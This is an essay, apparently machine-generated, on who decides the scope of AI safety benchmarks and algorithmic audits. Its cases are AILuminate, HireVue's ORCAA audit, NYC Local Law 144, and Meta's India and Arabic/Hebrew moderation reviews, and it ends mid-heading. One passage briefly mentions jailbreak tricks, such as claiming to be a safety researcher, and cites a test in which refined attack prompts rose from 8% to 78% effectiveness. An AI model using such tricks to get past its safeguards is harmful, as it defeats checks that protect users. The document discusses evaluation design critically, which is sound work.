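# Who decides what an AI safety test covers

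## What the scope of an AI safety test is and who sets it

An AI safety test checks how often, and under what conditions, an AI system does something harmful. Testers give the system questions or tasks, compare its behaviour with a written standard, and report a score, a grade or a list of faults. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a product, buyers when choosing one, and governments when writing rules. Nobody can test everything a system might do, so every test has a scope, which is the set of uses, harms, people and conditions it covers.

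AILuminate is a good first example because its makers wrote down most of their choices. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items and scoring rules for comparing AI models. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes people from universities and companies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. Its makers fixed the scope at five points.

They first defined the system and its use. Version 1.0 covers general-purpose chatbots that work in text and in American English. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so it does not cover problems that appear only later in a conversation.

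The next step was the list of harms, which has twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, suicide, privacy, defamation, hate, and unqualified advice on health, money, law or elections. The list omits bias, which MLCommons explains on its website by saying that bias needs a longer context or repeated interactions to appear. This explanation is only partly convincing, because MLCommons' own follow-up study tests for gender stereotypes with pairs of single prompts, and *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a rival suite of tests from Stanford, had already included discrimination among its six risk categories.

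The test covers two imaginary users, one who asks outright for harmful material and one who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. It leaves out expert attackers, who Ghosh and colleagues concede would get many more unsafe replies. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment.

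Three contractors wrote the 24,000 test prompts. Half are for practice and half are for the confidential official test, and each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Using the same number for every hazard is also a choice, because it makes defamation count as much as child sexual exploitation in the overall grade.

The last part of the scope is the standard for passing. A panel of AI models labels each reply as violating or not. Medical advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1% violating replies. The other four grades compare the system with a reference built from the two best-scoring small open models. A system graded "Good" is therefore roughly as safe as those models, which may not be safe enough for a clinic.

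The client is the organisation that commissions or pays for a test, usually the system's developer or operator, and the evaluator is the person or body that carries it out. An affected community consists of people who bear a system's consequences, whether or not they use it. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the result, including clients and regulators. Scoping usually starts from a domain map, a list or grid of what could go wrong in a field of use and for whom. Examples include AILuminate's twelve hazards and the Ethical Matrix that auditors of the hiring company HireVue filled in. Clients and evaluators can draw the map alone, collect specialists' judgements through a structured procedure (expert elicitation), or let outsiders help decide what to test (participatory scoping). A statute may prescribe part of the map for an impact assessment (a study of a project's likely effects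 made to inform a decision), as environmental law does for pipelines and railways.

### How an accurate test can mislead

Suppose a city puts a chatbot on its housing website. (The case and its numbers are invented.) An evaluator tests it thoroughly on single questions in English, where it gives harmful advice 1% of the time. Nobody tests long conversations or other languages, where it fails 20% of the time, and these make up 15% of use. The evaluator reports 1%. The true rate is

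0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 20% = 3.85%.

Out of 100,000 conversations, 850 go wrong in the tested part and 3,000 in the untested part, so the true failure rate is 3.85%. The evaluator made no measurement error. A bigger sample would make the reported 1% more precise, but it would not change the gap between the reported and true rates. That gap depends only on how much of the use is untested and how much worse the system does there (0.15 × 19 percentage points, or 2.85). If the developer halves the failure rate in the tested part, the reported rate also halves, but the true rate falls by only about 11%, to 3.425%.

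Even 3.85% is an average. If the untested share consists mostly of tenants who speak little English, those tenants face a one-in-five chance of harmful advice. If the untested uses are safer than the tested ones, the test overstates the danger.

In measurement theory, a construct is the thing a test is meant to measure, such as mathematical ability or safety. The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), used the term "construct underrepresentation" for tests that are too narrow and miss important parts of their construct. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time it is run while covering too little of what it is meant to measure. It is hard to tell what a test has missed if nobody defined the construct. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks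 had a contested definition of their construct or none.

AILuminate's results have already changed when testers considered a different kind of user. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) earned "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use. When testers added prompts built to break the models' safeguards, safety performance fell for every model tested.

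How often each kind of request comes up also matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by that category's share of real use. In the paper's data, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful prompts and 15.2% of sexual ones. But sexual requests made up 5.93% of a large collection of real conversations and hateful ones 0.14%, so the formula gives sexual content about 130 times the weight of hateful content. (The paper prints a lower product for sexual content than its own formula gives, which would make the ratio about 17 to 1.) The method leaves out any category that nobody listed, and it gives little weight to a rare catastrophe unless someone also accounts for severity. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish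 levels of severity.

### The case for limits

A wider test is not always better, because it takes more money and time. MLCommons had to interview and score prompt suppliers, with cost as one of the criteria. Every new language needs its own prompts and graders that can read the replies, and Ghosh and colleagues report that many African languages lack adequate AI graders. An evaluator who insists on covering everything may finish after the client has released the product.

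A test's scope must also be limited so that systems can be compared, because two scores mean little side by side unless both systems faced the same items. Kaiyom and colleagues complain that developers report results on narrow and idiosyncratic sets of tests. They cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers of leading models were using 12 by March 2024. If every affected community had its own list of test items, with no common one, a buyer could not compare two chatbots by their scores.

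The best argument for a narrow scope, I think most evaluators would agree, is that it allows a claim somebody can act on.

Unlike "This chatbot is safe", the claim "This chatbot refuses 99% of single English requests for bomb-making instructions" is specific enough for a buyer to check and a developer to work on. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Raji and colleagues, who called it "dangerous and deceptive" to present a benchmark dataset as general-purpose.

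Even a broad test requires choices. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues chose a very different scope from AILuminate's. They test whether a chatbot supports or undermines its users' learning, relationships and health, using 809 measures over simulated conversations of several turns. Ten models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations. The models' ranking changed with the weights given to different measures, so a good part of the decision had moved from choosing the measures to choosing their weights.

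Messick's view of validity suggests a compromise. He held that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score, not to the test itself, so a narrow test is sound as long as the claim is equally narrow. That requires evaluators to publish what they left out, and Yu and colleagues found that they did so for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in the study (34%). Ghosh and colleagues list their omissions at length, but they designed the single overall grade for non-technical people deciding whether to buy or release a system, who are the readers least likely to reach that list.

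### Degrees of participation

When someone has to choose, other people can have more or less say in the decision. The best-known scale for this comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) arranges eight kinds of participation as rungs, with examples from federal urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win residents' support or to correct their attitudes. Arnstein called these non-participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because residents hear and speak, and may sit on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give residents real power.

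Residents first gain a veto at the partnership level. In Philadelphia, a residents' council won five of the eleven seats on a policy committee, and the planning agency could not send a plan to the city council until it had settled its differences with the residents. The city council still had the final veto under federal law.

Two of Arnstein's examples of consultation concern scope. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else was possible, such as free prepaid health insurance. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents replied that the same shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. Consultation can therefore change what a plan covers, but it doesn't guarantee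 a change.

Arnstein admitted that the ladder treats residents and officials as two uniform groups, and that a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs. The ladder also measures only power. A community with a full veto could still overlook a serious technical hazard that a panel of engineers might catch.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) sets out a similar scale for AI with four modes. Developers may consult people about their preferences, include them in discussing ready-made options, collaborate with them on new designs, or let them own the process and its outcome. The framework also covers why participation is needed, what is open to discussion, who is involved, and what form participation takes, and a project can do well on one of these and badly on another.

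Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. None let them rule out AI as a solution, partly because the sample included only projects that had started as AI projects. Project leads picked the participants in 74 projects, and none of the papers described participants deliberating early on about how they would take part.

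These were design projects, not safety tests, and their authors had chosen to describe them as participatory, so ordinary practice is probably even less open. The interviewees mostly blamed limited participation on management targets and a lack of time and money. One said that "participatory" in practice meant two hours. Several teams used substitutes for participants, such as teachers speaking for children, or a model trained on people's stated preferences. But preferences can change, and one interviewee watched participants change their priorities during the exercise meant to record them. In a later review, *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) also complain that designers have often made the main decisions before participants arrive.

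*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives clearer examples of what participation can achieve at its best. Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people working on African languages, set its own agenda by vote and produced 46 translation benchmarks, most of them for languages that earlier research had neglected. Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days. They then refused to share the data with companies, which was also an unusually effective form of participation.

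Birhane and colleagues are equally firm that participation has limits. Some people are never invited, typically the worst-off and those without spare time. Companies can profit from volunteers' work, which is also a risk for Masakhane's benchmarks. The benefits are slow and hard to measure, and participants need enough technical knowledge to argue back. Above all, a private company's consultation cannot replace democratic politics on matters that require law.

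### Four questions for any test

A working group chose AILuminate's initial set of hazards by consensus. The group was open to anyone but consisted mainly of researchers and engineers. In *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, MLCommons lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among its member organisations. Their systems were also among the first that MLCommons graded.

Anyone able to volunteer for the working group could add to the test's scope, as could people who sent feedback on an earlier version. There was no public comment period.

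Ghosh and colleagues describe no power for affected communities to block the scope or stop the project. But organisations applying the standard may switch off the categories for sexual content and specialised advice if they consider them irrelevant.

AILuminate excludes bias, expert attackers and the accuracy of medical advice. It also excludes environmental impact, which it classes as untestable.

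## HireVue: a company commissions an audit of its hiring software

HireVue, an American company that sells software for recorded job interviews, hired an auditor for its own product and helped decide which part the auditor would examine. MLCommons, by contrast, wrote one test and applied it to many companies' chatbots. Applicants using HireVue answer set questions in front of a webcam, and an employer can have people watch the recordings or let HireVue's algorithms score them. HireVue (2021) counted more than 18 million video interviews for over 700 customers. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, reported that only about 20% of customers used the algorithmic scoring.

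In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's use of AI on interview videos was unfair and deceptive. HireVue denied doing anything illegal. Early in 2020 it stopped building facial analysis into new assessments. That April it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) to audit its hiring software, though no law required it to. The consultancy was led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had written *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a well-known book on the harm algorithms do.

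### Choosing what to audit

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers the "pre-built assessments" that employers used on early-career applicants, including students on college campuses. Algorithms scored applicants on eight competencies, such as adaptability, dependability and problem solving, based on their recorded answers and their performance in psychometric games. The software then ranked the applicants. Those at the top went on to an in-person interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

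ORCAA always starts from a single use case. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement for a US Senate forum, O'Neil (2023) explained that an auditor must know where a system runs, who uses it on whom, and for what decisions. The answers define the audit's scope and identify the stakeholders to interview. Whoever chooses the use case therefore largely determines what the audit covers before any outsider has spoken. HireVue made that choice itself, while ORCAA urged it to pick a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions about fairness. The outsiders then discussed how the chosen assessment could fail. Nothing in ORCAA's account suggests that anyone asked them which HireVue product most needed an audit.

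ORCAA sensibly wanted a hard case because there is more to learn from one. But it warned that this case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". Four weeks later, HireVue announced in a press release that ORCAA had audited "a representative use case".

HireVue stood by its wording. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup for its article *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* that HireVue had been open to a wider audit, but ORCAA had asked for a single use case. She said they had worked together to choose one with "substantial overlap" with the assessments most candidates take. That overlap may well exist, but ORCAA had declined to vouch for it in writing, and O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

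### Interviews and the Ethical Matrix

ORCAA asked each stakeholder how the assessment could fail and what that would mean for them. It spoke to HireVue's data science, psychology, legal and product teams. It also interviewed one of HireVue's customers, a researcher on AI fairness, and three organisations representing job candidates: Integrate Advisors for neuro-atypical candidates, and Jopwell and re:work for minority candidates. Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had also interviewed job candidates, but ORCAA lists no candidates, only the organisations speaking for them. Integrate Advisors had already worked for HireVue before the audit, checking interview questions for confusing wording.

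ORCAA then placed the answers in a grid it calls the Ethical Matrix, with stakeholders along one side and concerns along the other. The idea comes from the bioethicist Ben Mepham, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*. ORCAA did not publish the grid it filled in for HireVue, but its report describes the concerns in enough detail to reconstruct part of it. The report rarely attributes a concern to one group, so some entries below are inferences.

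| | Scores differ between groups | The format does not suit everyone | Candidates opt out or give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority candidates | Lower scores mean fewer interviews | The software may set short answers aside | Some groups may abandon the assessment more often |
| Neuro-atypical candidates | Employers rarely hold the data to check | Candidates may misread a question's wording | They may need another way to apply |
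| Employers | Legal risk under fair-hiring rules | Good applicants may score badly | The pool of applicants shrinks |

DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix* describes how auditors colour each cell green, amber or red, then list tasks for the most pressing concerns. ORCAA and HireVue ranked the concerns together. They asked which ones would threaten the algorithm's existence or be a "dealbreaker" for some stakeholder. This wording gives small groups some protection, because a concern only has to be a dealbreaker for one group. But the report does not mention any outsider helping to rank the concerns. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because outsiders supplied much of the domain map but HireVue and ORCAA decided what to do with it.

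### The adverse impact ratio

The concern with the best-developed test was bias in the scores. HireVue measured it with the adverse impact ratio, which is the passing rate of the lowest-performing group divided by that of the highest-performing group. In ORCAA's example, 75% of men and 70% of women pass, so the ratio is

0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93.

HireVue compared this ratio with a threshold of 0.8, the "four-fifths rule" of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. This rule of thumb is fairly lenient. If 75% of men pass, the women's rate can fall to 60% before the ratio reaches 0.8. A ratio above 0.8 counted as no evidence of practically significant harm, provided the sample had at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall.

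HireVue also tested whether chance could explain a gap. In an invented example, 200 men and 200 women take an assessment, and 75% of the men and 61% of the women pass. The ratio is 0.81, just above the threshold, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 300 trials. HireVue's policy was to withhold an assessment only if it failed both tests. This one fails only the second, so HireVue would presumably have advised employers not to reject anyone based on the scores.

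Calculating the ratio requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. HireVue could calculate it for gender, age, race and ethnicity. Stakeholders also mentioned religion, disability and national origin, but employers often do not collect this information and HireVue could not easily infer it. ORCAA described the work on these groups as "more exploratory". So a gap between men and women could stop a release, while disabled applicants mostly got clearer wording, advance notice of what the games would require, and a suggestion to contact the employer's diversity team. Disability was on the domain map, but it was left out of the most important measurement because employers often did not record it.

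### What ORCAA left out or took on trust

ORCAA disclosed most of the gaps. It did not examine HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes chosen by a particular employer, such as sales, length of service or performance reviews. These could inherit problems that the pre-built ones avoid. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* gives the example of a salesperson's total sales, which may depend more on the quality of the leads than on the person.

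ORCAA also assessed accuracy only in a limited sense. It concluded that the algorithms accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. The report does not establish whether applicants with high adaptability scores become good employees. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, argue that audits of hiring tools usually don't examine assumptions like this link between scores and job performance. They add that employers often use several tools in sequence. If an earlier tool shows a job advert mainly to men, even a fair interview algorithm will choose from a mostly male pool.

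ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances and certificates on data security because security was not its field. It also took HireVue's word on the progress of the promised fixes, which were the audit's main product. HireVue reported that three of the six measures listed to counter biased scores had been in place before the audit and the other three were in progress.

Critics were more troubled by ORCAA's methods. According to Brookings, ORCAA read the documentation for one assessment and held conversations, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access, and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the algorithm affected people.

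### What the interviews added

That choice did reveal a problem that a purely statistical audit would probably have missed. Stakeholders worried that the assessment's format would disadvantage some people. The software sent about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little speech to score, and an analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. A comparison of scores could not have revealed this difference, because these videos had no algorithmic score.

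HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap in how often candidates went to human review. ORCAA does not report how those candidates scored afterwards. For someone who answers "I don't know", an automatic low score could be worse than a review by a sympathetic human.

Concerned about people opting out, HireVue checked its historical data and found suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment they had started. It could not tell from the data who gave up before starting, so it planned a survey of job-seekers. It also began to study accents. Zuloaga told Kahn that the range of people ORCAA consulted had struck her, and that the company's data might contain a hidden bias because some candidates are more comfortable than others being interviewed by software.

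The public argument was mainly about HireVue's press release, which quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Several technology publications accused HireVue of misrepresenting a narrow audit. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing and so undermined the whole field. HireVue replied that the press release named the scenario that was audited and that it had made the report public. Brookings objected that people had to accept a nondisclosure agreement to read the report.

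Some of the criticism went too far. Brookings said ORCAA had conceded that the audit was unrepresentative and missed the models most likely to be biased. ORCAA had written only that the audit was "not necessarily" representative, and it had asked for a case that would raise hard fairness questions.

### Clients who choose their auditors

Unlike some companies, HireVue agreed to an audit. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because a company's lawyers fear that an audit will find a problem the company cannot fix, and that it could then no longer plead ignorance. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, had turned down clients who demanded to review her audits before publication, but such clients can look for another auditor. A buyer of hiring software cannot easily tell a strict audit from a lenient one, because there are no standards for what an audit must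 include and nondisclosure agreements stop auditors from comparing their work.

Brookings argues that this pressure operates even on honest auditors, because only those who sell their services stay in business. As a counter-example, it cites an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring company, by researchers at Northeastern University. The researchers examined seven models, some picked at random from recent clients, and did not tell Pymetrics in advance what they would do. They had access to source code and data, were paid before delivering results, and kept the right to publish. Like HireVue's auditor, they were paid by the company they audited, but they also had university jobs. Those jobs are a plausible explanation for the difference between the audits, though two cases are too few to prove it.

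Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, looked at far more cases. They reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies. They found that consultancies' audits were "subordinate to client needs", and that HireVue had defined both the scope of its audit and how much impact it would have. For most consultancy work they could find no clear effect. (They list the end of facial analysis among the changes HireVue announced after the audit, but ORCAA's own table shows that it began earlier.)

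Journalists had the most effect. After their investigations, for example, the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing adverts. Civil society groups were also effective, often through the courts. This comparison probably favours both groups, since Birhane and colleagues picked prominent organisations and a consultancy's successes may appear only in confidential reports.

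Birhane and colleagues also found that audits achieve more when they name a specific target, objective and desired response. They cite criticism that the HireVue audit was too high-level to support any particular demand. Other critics called it too narrow, and both complaints are fair. ORCAA covered only one product, and it produced a list of worries and plans, with no independent measurements that an applicant or regulator could use as evidence against the company. Birhane and colleagues warn that too narrow a scope can hide wider problems, so the need for a specific demand does not justify choosing an easy target.

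Several auditors have proposed ways to weaken the client's control. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who work for or with the auditing company BABL AI, list government selection of auditors, legal liability for false assurance, and a ban on selling other services to the same client. They would have companies run their own tests and auditors verify the evidence, since an auditor who runs the tests may be a poor judge of them. Brookings would instead give auditors direct access to data, code or models and tell them not to assume good faith. Either approach would be stricter than accepting a company's word that it has made its fixes. The same issue arises with the most capable AI models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes how their developers have chosen whether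 to admit outside auditors and on what terms.

### New York writes a scope into law

A legislature can take part of the decision away from the client. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

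The auditor must report an impact ratio much like HireVue's: each group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The required groups are race or ethnicity, sex, and combinations of the two. Checking race and sex only separately can miss a large disparity. Suppose a tool screens equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and passes 80% of the white men and Black women but 60% of the white women and Black men. Men and women each pass at 70%, as do white and Black applicants, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1. But across the four combined groups, the lowest ratio is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

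In another respect the law requires less than HireVue was already doing, because it leaves out age. It also leaves out disability. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring, in 2023, concerned software that rejected older applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built a tool for complying with the law, count demographic inclusiveness among the law's problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

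The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies only on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The automatic rejections in HireVue's use case would probably qualify. But an employer could use the same software without an audit if it gave the score the same weight as the applicant's CV.

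The law sets no pass mark, and the employer still hires the auditor. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require an employer to act on a disparity the audit reveals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

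For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, since an employer without an audit might not use an automated hiring tool or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. They called this uncertainty "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the tools are fair or that employers with worse figures kept them private. Employers have a strong incentive to withhold bad figures, because a discrimination suit based on a published audit could cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

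A state review later showed that some of the missing audits were probably violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential cases of non-compliance where DCWP had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In a newsletter reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the Comptroller said DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Non-disclosure also weakens a system that relies on complaints, because applicants cannot complain about a tool they don't know is being used.

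DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026 it had a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspectors should catch more employers who hide a tool that the law covers. But they can do little about an employer who gives the software's score no more weight than the CV, because DCWP's definition puts that employer outside the law.

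## Meta in India: a complaint left out of a human rights assessment

HireVue at least measured the bias that outsiders worried about most, for the groups it had data on. Facebook's owner, Meta, hired a law firm to carry out a human rights impact assessment of Facebook in India. Several people the firm interviewed alleged bias in content moderation, the work of deciding which posts break the rules, but the firm did not assess whether they were right. Meta moderates posts with human reviewers and with classifiers, algorithms that sort posts by type and flag likely violations.

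Meta (2022) gives the chronology in its first annual human rights report. In several 2019 reports, civil society groups criticised Facebook's rules and moderation in India. Late that year Meta commissioned an assessment from the American firm Foley Hoag, and the project began in March 2020. The assessors interviewed 40 civil society representatives, academics and journalists, whose names they kept from Meta. They also reviewed Meta's policies and some of the content, and drew on a survey of more than 2,000 people. The research ended on 30 June 2021.

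The bias complaint became a public scandal during the research. Rai (2020), in *Facebook under scrutiny following report that it was soft on India*, described the accusation that Facebook had tolerated alleged hate speech by a lawmaker from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) to protect its business. According to TIME, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's top executive in India, had stepped in to stop the company removing the accounts of BJP members, some of whom had called for violence against Muslims. Das resigned that October, when Foley Hoag still had eight months of research left.

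### The four-page summary

Meta published a four-page summary of the assessment in July 2022, a year after the research ended. It reports that Meta's platforms could be connected to hate speech, discrimination and violations of privacy and security, and attributes these risks to "third parties". It also mentions that users had difficulty reporting content and that Meta had difficulty enforcing its rules across languages. It notes that interviewees made several allegations of bias and that the assessors "did not assess or reach conclusions about whether such bias existed".

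The summary lists the areas that Foley Hoag's recommendations covered, such as content moderation and oversight, but not the recommendations themselves. It then describes what Meta had done or planned to do. Meta had been far more open about other assessments. It published the full text of those on Myanmar and on encrypted messaging. For the Philippines, it disclosed that there were 40 recommendations and that it would carry out 24 fully, carry out seven partly and study the other nine.

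Some interviewees noticed that their evidence was missing from the summary. Ritumbra Manuvie, a legal scholar, told TIME that she and others had warned Foley Hoag about groups using Facebook to hunt down interfaith couples and publish their personal details, but the summary does not mention this.

Meta promised a few things, including a prototype test for applying the Rabat principles, a UN standard on incitement to hatred. Human Rights Watch's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* and Access Now's *Meta must disclose India’s Human Rights Impact Assessment* therefore overstate their criticism when they say Meta committed to nothing. But outsiders can't tell whether Meta's promises address Foley Hoag's recommendations.

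### The duty to communicate

Much of the dispute concerned the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council approved in 2011. Meta committed itself to them in its human rights policy, although they are not a treaty. Companies should assess their effects on human rights through "meaningful consultation" with people who may be affected (Principle 18) and communicate what they are doing about those effects (Principle 21). Their disclosures should give outsiders enough information to judge whether the response is adequate (Principle 21(b)), without endangering affected people or staff or breaching legitimate commercial confidentiality (Principle 21(c)).

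Meta cited paragraph (c) and said it had published only a synthesis in order to reduce security risks. The campaign group Ekō (2023) reports that Meta later told shareholders the risks were to its employees. That fear was reasonable, since a Washington Post investigation later described how India's government and its allies had pressured American technology companies to submit to the government's power, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* citation.

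The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 replied in *Meta* that the company could have removed the dangerous details and published the rest. This seems right. Principle 21 does not clearly require a company to publish every assessment in full. A good summary could satisfy paragraph (b), but it must include the recommendations so that readers can compare the company's response with them. The danger of publishing a finding also does not explain why the assessors made no finding on bias.

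### Who left the question out?

In November 2021, rights groups said that executives on Meta's human rights team had narrowed the draft's scope and were delaying it, according to the opening of a Wall Street Journal story that its reporter posted as *India Journalism* (2021). Ratik Asokan of India Civil Watch International, which had given evidence to Foley Hoag, said, "They are trying to kill it." Asokan said Meta had raised technical objections through the law firm, such as changing the definition of hate speech and therefore what the report could include.

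In January 2022, 21 organisations asked Meta to release the full, unredacted assessment. Their letter, APC's *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022), objected to the human rights team shaping the assessment in any way. Meta's director of human rights policy, Miranda Sissons, replied that the work was complex and the company wanted it to be thorough. According to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, Meta did not answer questions about the alleged narrowing, and Foley Hoag said it had taken "numerous steps" to ensure a fair and independent assessment. After the summary appeared, Meta told Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to publish anything more.

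Meta has stated that interviewees alleged bias and that the assessors did not assess it. The claim that Meta narrowed the scope is an allegation by people who had contributed evidence and heard about the draft. Asokan's example concerns the definition of hate speech, so even if it is accurate, it does not show that Meta removed the question of bias. A client may also have honest reasons to dispute a draft.

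The public record does not show who excluded the question. Meta may never have asked it, Foley Hoag may have decided that it lacked the data or the time, or one of them may have dropped it later. Meta's contract with the firm would probably rule out some of these explanations. ARTICLE 19 asked Meta to publish the terms of such contracts in future, including who may review and release a report. It also wanted contributors to see all the findings, even those too sensitive to publish.

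As in the HireVue audit, interviewees could influence the evidence, but they could not make the assessors answer a question or make Meta publish the result. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation. The promise of anonymity protected them, but it meant that anyone who wanted to challenge the summary had to give up that protection and speak publicly.

### A review that had to ask about bias

Meta commissioned another review to examine bias. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing or hiding their posts. The Oversight Board rules on disputed posts and gives Meta non-binding advice. That September, it recommended an independent examination of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including when it used automation. It also asked Meta to publish the conclusions (recommendation reprinted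 in Meta, 2025).

Meta hired the consultancy BSR, which conducted its review from September 2021 to April 2022. BSR was no more independent of Meta than Foley Hoag was, because Meta paid for both reviews and had also commissioned BSR's assessment of encrypted messaging.

The Board had not defined bias, so BSR distinguished intentional bias, where Meta deliberately treated some people differently, from unintentional bias, where a seemingly neutral rule or system affected some people differently. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected people, examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed internal data on how people and algorithms had handled Arabic and Hebrew content.

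It found no intentional bias but several instances of unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Relative to the number of speakers, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its systems flagged far more Arabic posts. The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on the Palestinian dialect, and posts may have gone to reviewers who did not understand it. Meta's rules against praising terrorist organisations also affected Palestinians more, because Hamas governed Gaza and the rules made no exception for praising its work as a government.

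One of the simpler errors occurred when a contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade. Meta's search then hid the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Meta also wrongly removed some Israelis' posts and left up incitement against them, and it had no figures on how much antisemitic content its platforms carried.

BSR acknowledged that nobody knew how often posts in each language broke the rules, so its comparison cannot show by itself that moderation was worse in Arabic. Suppose, hypothetically, that Meta removes 1,000 posts from one group of 10,000 users and 200 from another group of the same size, and that 10% of the removals in each group are mistakes. The first group has 100 wrongful removals and the second has 20, a fivefold difference per user, although the moderators are equally accurate. The missing Hebrew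 classifier and the problems with dialect make it more likely that moderation was worse in Arabic, and users whose posts are wrongly removed are harmed either way. The finding on intent is weaker, because BSR relied on interviews and on data that Meta supplied, and people who favour one side rarely admit it to a consultant.

### What came of the BSR review

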